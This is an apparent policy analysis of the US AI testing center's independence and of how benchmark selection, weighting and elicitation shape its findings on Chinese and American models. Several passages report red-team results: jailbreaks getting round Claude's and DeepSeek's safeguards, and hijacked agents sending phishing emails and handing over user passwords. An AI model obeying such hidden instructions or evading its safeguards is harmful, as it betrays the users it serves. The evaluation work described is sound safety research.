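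A May 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science" had already shifted enforcement of such policies to a political appointee in each agency, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The order also calls for research free from conflicts of interest and for protection of dissenting views, so its supporters can present it as a safeguard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary* argues that it makes political interference easier under the pretence of preventing it. The Commerce Department issued its own Gold Standard Science order on the day it revised the integrity policy. That order's title includes the aim to "Cement America's Global Technological Leadership", which will not reassure readers worried about the center's conflict of interest.

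Complaints can also take a long time. For bureaus without their own procedures, the department allows 14 days to assess an allegation, 120 to investigate, 30 to write a report and 7 to decide, a total of 171 days, while the Fable controls lasted 18. The integrity officer selects all five investigators, who are department employees. NIST's own procedures would take precedence if they are still in force, and a complaint about someone working directly under the secretary or deputy secretary would go to the inspector general. The policy binds only people at the department or working with it under an agreement, so it would not normally cover a White House official who pressured a tester.

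The importance of the August revision is easy to overstate, because the old wording was still in force when Burns lost the job in April and when the administration stopped the center's reports in June. Either the administration had legitimate reasons for stopping the reports or nobody enforced the rule. But testers have certainly lost a sentence they could cite when refusing a request.

### Access to closed and open models

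The firms also have influence over the center's work. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and runs the model on computers it controls. The center therefore needs the company's consent to test one before release, and the company can withdraw that consent.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect an honest institute. Suppose it expects to test ten more models from a firm, and that describing a weakness bluntly, rather than in milder but equally accurate words, raises the chance of losing access to all ten by 5 percentage points. The institute would then lose half a future test on average, or two if the increase is 20 points. An official who thinks those tests would do more good than the blunt wording will choose the milder wording even if the firm has made no threat, and may do so in the public interest.

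The maker of an open-weight model cannot punish a tester by cutting off access, because anyone can download the model and run it without the maker's servers. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, could not revoke access to its open-weight model Kimi K3 when UK AISI and the US center examined the model in July 2026 and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

The strongest Chinese models are often open and the strongest American ones are usually closed, so the power to withhold access protects American firms from the American institute far more than it protects Chinese firms. The institute could therefore write more gently about home firms even if its staff cared nothing about nationality. Comparing its reports on American open-weight models with those on American closed models would test this. If it treated only the closed models gently, fear of losing access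 would be a better explanation than patriotism.

If the center lost an agreement with a developer, it could still test a model through an ordinary customer account once the model was on sale. By then, however, the public would have the model too, and the company might recognise the testing and close the account. The center would also have to test with the safeguards on, because it would lose the versions with reduced or removed safeguards that developers provide under the agreements.

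It is hard to know how often firms use this leverage. Anthropic kept its agreement after the British and American institutes reported that testers could routinely get round Claude's safeguards, so one bad report does not always end a relationship. Companies also have reasons to stay. The government buys their products and has shown that it can take a model off the market. Companies can also publicize a favourable opinion from its testers, as Anthropic did when it quoted the center's praise. If only one firm left, it would face questions about what it was hiding.

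Staying out from the start seems to have been easier than leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help the institute in early 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI did not and signed a testing agreement only in May 2026. That month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. Khanna asked Lutnick for the reason in August. Outsiders don't have the agreements' full terms, so they cannot tell how easily a dissatisfied company could leave.

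### People who move between firms and institutes

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by building one. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with their operators' intentions. Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. UK AISI also recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for this expertise.

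A tester with this background may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to go back. Federal ethics rules address some of these conflicts. They bar employees from official matters that would affect their own finances, and generally from specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency gives permission. The rules also cover employees who have begun looking for a job with a company, but they can do little about a tester who only hopes to work there in three years. They also don't address shared assumptions. Someone who spent years at a laboratory that considered a certain risk remote may not think to test for it.

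A ban on hiring from the firms would probably make testing worse, because less experienced testers would miss more flaws. A tester who wants a job at a firm might try to impress it by finding flaws that its own staff missed. The career incentive could therefore make testers tougher in private but softer in their public statements, because public criticism would embarrass the future employer.

Complaints about such ties come from more than one political side. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, hired staff linked to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that those staff later pushed policies Anthropic supported. The story concerns the White House rather than the testing institute, but like the removal of Burns, it shows how readily people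 treat officials' careers as evidence of allegiance, whatever the officials have done.

### Capture and political control

Economists and political scientists call one version of this problem regulatory capture. The classic account, George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treats regulation as something an industry acquires. A few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while its cost is spread over millions of people who barely notice it, so only the firms organise. Politicians supply the rule in return for votes and money.

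Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that later writers were too quick to see capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they defined it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. To show capture, an investigator must establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for this.

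The American record does not meet that standard. The center is not a regulator, although the idea extends easily to testing. The larger difficulty is that public evidence does not establish intent by the industry. It does not show that any company asked the administration to stop the center's reports, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a former employee removed from the center's leadership. A firm that used access to obtain milder reports would fit the definition much better. The events of 2026 look more like political control, in which ministers act for their own reasons and the industry sometimes benefits and sometimes suffers. Political control also requires different remedies, because a ban on company gifts or a cooling-off period for staff does not stop a minister from dismissing the director.

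Legal protection against ministers may not work as written, either. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored how much independence each country's law gave its central bank and counted how often the bank's governor changed. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where governor turnover was the more informative measure.

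The US center has no legal independence, and Kelly, Burns and Fall all left within eighteen months. Their departures do not prove a lack of independence, since three is a small sample and people leave new agencies for ordinary reasons. Long tenure would not prove independence either, because a director can stay for years by avoiding conflict.

### Closeness to power and the bills in Congress

Some people argued to the Associated Press that the center should be closer to the president, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable episode supports their argument, since the center's testing apparently had little influence compared with the advice of people with better access to Trump. Britain is a more encouraging example. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre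 and contributes to regulators' work.

This is a good argument about the government's own use of the findings, but it is less persuasive for readers abroad, who have more reason to question a report that passed through the White House. The center could serve both to some extent if its testers settled the wording of a finding before briefing officials.

In late June 2026, the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Appropriations Committee had set that amount as the ceiling, and a procedural rule blocked attempts to go higher. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do "a little bit better, and a little bit more." The bill would also make it harder for a later administration to abolish the center.

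The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the center, enough to overtake UK AISI in funding, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. By July the sponsors had not introduced the full bill, because a provision overriding state AI laws had cost it most Democrats' support. They were trying to pass parts of it separately.

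Both bills would leave the center in the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State instead, because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety testing. Those departments could have conflicts too. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War buys their models and has declared one of the companies a supply-chain risk. State would have to explain an adverse finding to the same foreign governments that the United States is asking to adopt American AI.

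## Where favouritism can enter the design of a test

Testers under pressure can produce a welcome result without falsifying a score. Before testing, they choose the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed marking), the comparison models, the elicitation budget and the pass mark. Afterwards, someone decides which finding goes at the top of the report. Any of these choices can change the conclusion substantially, even if every published number is accurate. The US center's reports on Chinese models are useful for studying these effects because they contain enough detail for an outsider to redo much of the arithmetic.

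### Choices that change the conclusion

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks that it had picked itself. The newsletter writer scaling01 counted 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes tested only the model's hacking ability and placed it "significantly below" the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Both results can be right, because a company tends to publish the tests its model does well on, while security institutes look for dangerous abilities.

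The choice of comparison model matters as much. In December 2025 CAISI, as the US center was then called, published a table of seven models' scores on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5 on all eight, but higher than gpt-oss, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, on six. A press officer could truthfully use the same table to report that a Chinese model trails an American rival or beats one, depending on which OpenAI model is chosen for the comparison.

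The institutes compared Kimi K3 with a group of top American models, which they did not name. Those models averaged 76.2 percent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. Against those two, Kimi K3 would be six to nine points behind instead of 44. This comparison is rough because the set-ups may have differed. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 21.4 percent in the earlier report and 24 percent in the later one.

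Differences in elicitation can change a score by several points without anyone intending it. The center ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A tester who had not read Z.ai's instructions would have published the lower scores in good faith. DeepSeek reports that its V4 Pro model scored 80.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, according to Codesota (2026), a website that collects published results. The US center measured 74 percent. It says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software tools and budgets.

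Even an equal budget can favour some models, depending on how it is measured. On two of its benchmarks, the center allowed every model a million "weighted tokens". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the weighting counts output in full and input at a fraction. A model that reasons at length reaches the limit sooner than a terse one. If the testers had given every model the same number of dollars instead, a cheap model could have worked for longer. Neither rule is dishonest, and the center publishes the one it used, but an official who knew which models were wordy or cheap could predict which ones each rule would help.

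ExploitBench also shows how the choice of pass mark can change a result. It tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with partial credit for steps along the way. Kimi K3's score of 32 percent consists of partial credit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. A tester could reassure the public about Kimi K3 by setting the pass mark at code execution and reporting zero, or alarm the public by counting every crash the model caused.

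The last choice is how to word the opening summary, which is usually the part that most readers see. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. In their opening summary, they wrote that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Further down, they reported that it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. Someone who runs the computers at a small hospital would probably have wanted to read that conclusion first.

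Hacking scores are also unusual because a high one makes a model look both capable and dangerous. When the institutes wrote that Kimi K3 trailed the American models, they were also reporting that the American models were better at breaking into networks. A government would push these scores up if it wanted to boast about its firms, and down if it wanted to hide the dangers of their models.

### One ability score from nine benchmarks

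The center's conclusions about DeepSeek V4 Pro depend heavily on how it combined the test results. CAISI (2026) published the evaluation on 1 May and called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The testers used nine benchmarks in five subjects. The table gives each model's score as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
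| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School mathematics contest | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
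| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |

A plain average of these columns would be hard to interpret, since a ten-point gap on an easy test does not reflect the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap on a hard one. The center therefore used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats the models as students and jointly estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

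In the simple version that the center chose, model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a system's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, its probability of success p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two systems attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. If the statistical model is right, that difference describes how far apart the two systems are on every task.

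The center then stretched the ability scale so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. (In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI described the scale as a tenfold change in odds for every 400 points. That is slightly steeper and gives a ratio of about 14, so the "three" in May was probably a rounded figure.)

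In the table, the two models tie on one mathematics contest and stand 39 points apart on hacking, so the tasks probably don't all depend on a single ability, as the method assumes. When a model is good at some subjects and poor at others, its overall score depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each subject equally. Hacking and abstract puzzles have one benchmark each in the table, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics contest counts for a fifteenth.

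As a result, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond together carry about half the weight, although they are only three of the nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by an average of 14 percentage points when all nine count equally, and by 20 with the center's weights. The center's choice is easy to defend, since otherwise three very similar mathematics contests would account for a third of the result. Still, a reader who cares mainly about science and mathematics would find a much smaller gap in the same table.

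### How the score becomes eight months

The center plotted every model's score against its release date and drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The statement that DeepSeek was about eight months behind is based on this comparison.

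The statistical margin on the score barely changes the estimated lag of eight months. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, the American frontier rose by some 460 points between August and April, or about 54 points a month, so an error of 28 points shifts the lag by about two weeks. But that margin covers only chance variation in the scores, and the choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, so the lag on those tests was about two months instead of eight.

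### Small gaps on six benchmarks, large gaps on three

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by an average of 4 points on the six benchmarks at the top of the table, all of them public, and by 35 on the remaining three. The center may have chosen those three to embarrass a Chinese company, but the same pattern would appear if the public tests were too easy to separate the models, or if DeepSeek had trained its model for them.

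Some of the public tests were certainly too easy to show much of a lead. GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent in the mathematics contests. The center's own formula predicts small gaps on easy tests. With 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should score 99.6 percent on tasks that DeepSeek solves 95 percent of the time, a gap of less than 5 points. On tasks that DeepSeek solves 40 percent of the time, the same difference in ability should produce a gap of 49 points.

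That does not explain the SWE-Bench Verified results, however. DeepSeek scored 74 percent, so GPT-5.5 should have scored about 97 if the tasks were equally hard, but it scored 81. Higher scores were possible, since in its July report, CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly 90. The expected gap would be smaller if the tasks varied widely in difficulty, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference. DeepSeek seems to be closer to the frontier at this kind of software repair than its overall score suggests.

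DeepSeek's scores on the public tests may also be inflated. A model's training data can contain the answers, which testers call contamination, or its developer can keep adjusting it until its scores on well-known benchmarks rise. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) thought this plausible for open-weight models generally, because they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, since DeepSeek averages 88 percent on the six public tests and Opus 87 percent, but Opus leads by 16 points on the other three.

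The hard tests may separate the very best models from all others, whatever their country. That is a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's results than biased test selection or practice on the public benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost exactly the same pattern as DeepSeek. It trails its larger relative GPT-5.5 by an average of 7 points on the six public tests, by 37 on PortBench and by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the center picked the hard tests to hurt Chinese models, its choice also hurt an OpenAI model. And if DeepSeek's public scores come from practising on the benchmarks, OpenAI presumably did something similar with GPT-5.4 mini.

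Secrecy does not explain the pattern either, because a large gap also appears on tests that a Chinese developer could have downloaded and studied. The center kept PortBench private, and outsiders have little access to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the center built CTF-Archive-Diamond from challenges on a public teaching platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 did badly in July, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

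The center built two of the three difficult benchmarks itself, but a similar result on the third reduces the concern about favouritism. That benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to a nonprofit that takes donations from AI companies, among others, but gives sponsors no privileged access to its hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*. GPT-5.5 leads by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, close to its leads of 34 and 39 points on the center's own tests. The benchmark's semi-private set has 120 puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so chance alone would typically move the difference between two models by about 6 points.

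Hidden tests may have a small bias in the other direction. The center reaches closed models through a cloud service but runs open ones on servers it controls, so hidden tasks are more likely to leak to an American developer than to a Chinese one. There is no evidence that any company has used the hidden tasks, but "semi-private" means that some outsiders may have seen the puzzles.

Overall, the evidence suggests a real gap on long or unfamiliar tasks, which the easier public tests hide and some tuning by DeepSeek may hide further. There is little evidence that the center rigged the list. The eight-month figure is less certain than the gap itself because it depends on which subjects are included and how they are weighted.

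### The center's defence

CAISI wrote that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. This is the right precaution, but readers have to take it on trust because the report doesn't link to a dated copy of the plan. Committing in advance also doesn't stop testers from choosing benchmarks by the results they expect. CAISI had already found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and hacking, so it could have guessed which new tests they would do badly on.

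The center was less careful in one of its charts. Beside the results that DeepSeek had selected, it plotted only the benchmarks from its own set on which DeepSeek lagged. The caption makes this clear and the full table appears elsewhere in the report, but a journalist who copied the chart would pass on only a selection of the results. The center also changes its benchmarks between reports. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its results and added ExploitBench, so a reader cannot assume that a commitment made for one report applies to the next.

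To check that it had installed V4 Pro correctly, the center repeated DeepSeek's own test on GPQA-Diamond and got 90 percent, against the company's 90.1. The close match rules out a badly broken installation. It is weaker evidence about the large gaps on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, because GPQA is multiple choice, while those tests require the model to work through many steps with software tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, which also needs tools, the center's result was more than 6 points below DeepSeek's. The center used the same tools and token budgets for every model, so the shortfall may have affected all of them equally. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's results on a task with tools would have been more convincing.

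The finding on price is better evidence of good faith. To compare costs, the center removed American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 overall against DeepSeek's 800. The center then compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The center excluded PortBench because its costing method could not handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

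The center included among its key findings that a Chinese competitor offered similar performance for less money, even though this did not help a department that promotes American AI exports. An official who wanted a different result could have changed the filter, for example to admit a weaker American model that cost less.

### Other estimates of the gap

Other organisations also measure the gap between American and Chinese models, though not all of them measure the same thing. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Using data from 2023 to December 2025, it found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The center's figure of eight months is close to that average, which is hard to reconcile with a grossly unfair test.

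Epoch AI's newer figure of four months, for January to May 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whatever their country, so it does not contradict the earlier figure. Most leading Chinese models are open, so the two comparisons overlap a great deal. The newer estimate also favours the trailing model, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant amount. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

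Epoch and the center may also measure the lag from different dates. The center named an older American model of similar ability and gave its release date. Epoch looks for the last day on which the best American model was still no better than the Chinese one. In Epoch's scores, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. The lag is about eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and about five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. Two honest analysts could therefore differ by three months because of the definition alone.

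UK AISI has also estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
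| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models of similar ability | About 2 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models of similar ability | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, through The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months |

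The direction of change is also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the center's May chart showed a widening gap, while an index from the private testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It added that the center probably had a political agenda. The criticism of the trend is fair, since adding one or two models can change the slope of a trend line drawn through only a handful. The suspicion about motive fits less well with the center's next full report, which showed a smaller lag because GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2.

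All of these figures go out of date quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that by late October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had moved above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The eight-month figure was reasonable in spring, but quoting it in December 2026 as the current state of the race would be a misuse of it.

### The September 2025 study of DeepSeek

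The center's earlier study of DeepSeek, which followed an order in the AI Action Plan, is more open to criticism. The testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's models did even worse on the security tests. When testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

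A difference of 94 to 8 is too large to blame on a slightly unfair prompt or budget, but the choice of comparison could still affect what it means. An open-weight model runs on the customer's own machines without the extra filters that a company like Anthropic can put around a closed one. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the safeguards of closed American models with those filters on and added none to the open Chinese models, because that is how people would actually use them. This comparison is sensible for advising buyers, but it is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American ones, because the results reflect both the training and the filters.

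The study's claim about cost was weaker. NIST used a heading that claimed DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Under it, NIST wrote that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. This one example shows that a buyer could pay less for an American model, but the heading was about American models in general. The center's opposite result in May 2026 does not refute the claim, because both companies had new models and prices by then. But it suggests that neither result is much evidence about the two countries' AI industries.

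Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further than the testers and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The testers had examined three models from one Chinese company, and their results don't cover French or Canadian models. His statement is near the top of the official announcement, where a busy reader is likely to take it for a finding. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that the report might win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

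In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford attacked the study as industrial policy presented as science. Hartford complained that the center had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias, and relied on private benchmarks that nobody else could check. Hartford also stressed that the study contained no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, and that a user who runs the model at home sends no data to China.

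Hartford makes AI models with the usual refusals removed, so has a different kind of interest in playing down a jailbreaking result. The complaint about open models is also partly wrong, because gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the study. But the underlying point is reasonable. Hartford thinks gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. If so, much of the security gap may be between open and closed models, which an average for all the American models would hide. Publishing the gpt-oss result next to DeepSeek's would be a fairer comparison than any average.

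Outsiders cannot check a private benchmark, but once testers publish it, developers can train for it. The center could let a second institute run the hidden tasks, or publish old tasks as it retires them. Without some such arrangement, a foreign reader has to take the difficulty and fairness of PortBench largely on trust.

The complaint about political bias is the hardest to answer. The center measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. A test built from one government's talking points can detect only that government's influence, however accurately the testers score it. An institute in another country might also want to know whether American models favour the US government's views. The center later stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda, and Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department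 in August whether it would test for propaganda again. This removed a test that could only count against foreign firms, but it also deprived readers of information they had reason to want.

Some later results were better for Chinese developers. In July 2026 the center reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2, that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, and that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. The center also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build working attacks on software and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. This mix of good and bad results is roughly what one would expect from testers who report whatever they find.

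### Severity towards rivals and leniency at home

Even if the center had treated DeepSeek unfairly, this would not prove that it goes easy on American firms, because officials could exaggerate a rival's faults in public and still examine home firms strictly. An institute could also be fair to foreign companies while protecting its own, so the good evidence that the center was fair to DeepSeek does not prove that it is strict with American firms.

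Suppose a laboratory with no stake in either country finds a serious weakness in ten American and ten Chinese models, and a national institute in the United States then examines the same twenty. In the first case, the institute reports the weakness in nine models from each country and gives the other two clean reports. In the second, it reports the weakness in the same nine Chinese models but only five American ones, and gives the rest clean reports. Its leniency rate (the share of the laboratory's adverse findings about home firms that the institute reports as clean) is 10 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. A reader who saw only the institute's reports on Chinese models could not tell the two cases apart, because those reports are the same in both.

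The comparison with foreign firms is still necessary. If the institute caught five out of ten weaknesses in both home and foreign firms' models, its leniency rate would again be 50 percent, but the cause would be weak testing instead of favouritism. A larger shortfall for home firms than for foreign ones, measured against the same outside laboratory, would be evidence of favouritism.

For the comparison to be fair, both sets of testers would need the same version of each model, the same access and similar budgets, and would have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious. An intermediary could also give the institute's testers the models without names. The testers might still recognize some models by their style, but if they found more faults in American models when the names were hidden than when they were shown, the label must have influenced them. Outsiders cannot run the simpler comparison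 from published reports, because the center has released so little about American models in comparable detail.

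## Which results are published and which are withheld

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that companies had not yet released. By then it had published five reports on particular models, two about American models and three about Chinese ones. Some accounts confuse the number of evaluations with the number of published reports. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes the 40 evaluations as a "public track record", although most of them are unpublished.

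The total is also ambiguous. The center gave the number of "such evaluations" right after describing its agreements with developers, so the total may cover only tests under those agreements. In that case, it excludes the Chinese models, and the center had published less than 5 percent of its evaluations of domestic firms. If the total covers every test, the center had published at most one in eight of them.

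### The public reports

| Date | Model | Developer and country | Adverse findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Yes. Jailbreaks usually got round the safeguards |
| 18 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Slight. Some new hacking skill, no results on safeguards |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Yes. Very weak against jailbreaks and hijacking |
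| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Censorship only |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | No. Ability and cost only |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Yes, with some good results on security |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Yes. Safeguards did not stop attempted cyberattacks |

UK AISI was a partner in the two American reports and the one on Kimi K3. A more generous count would include an item NIST lists on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, and would bring the Chinese total to six. It would also include a trial from autumn 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 through three benchmarks, and would bring the American total to three. But the three institutes explained that they wanted to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new results, and that two of the benchmarks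 were probably too easy. On a very loose definition, a notice NIST lists about the center's collaboration with leading American developers could count too.

In the table, one of the two reports on American companies and three of the five on Chinese companies clearly describe a weak safeguard or a dangerous ability. With so few reports, that difference means very little. The dates show a clearer pattern. Both reports on American companies came out in the last months of the Biden administration, and every report in the table since then has been about a Chinese company.

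The American institute, then called US AISI, was candid about Anthropic in 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model's safeguards were weak and that, with access to bioinformatics software, the model sometimes did better than human experts on biology research questions. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) was more than 45 pages long and included the prompt for the model that graded the safeguard tests. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the results "significant shortcomings". The institutes used milder language and noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, but readers could still see how badly the safeguards had done.

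A month later, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* included no results on safeguards, the subject on which Claude had done worst. The institutes gave no reason. They may have run out of time, since they had the model for only a limited period before its release. In the American hacking tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. On UK AISI's easier hacking challenges, however, o1 scored 36 percent and the best comparison model 46 percent. The American results were published even though experts from the NSA, an intelligence service, helped with the tests.

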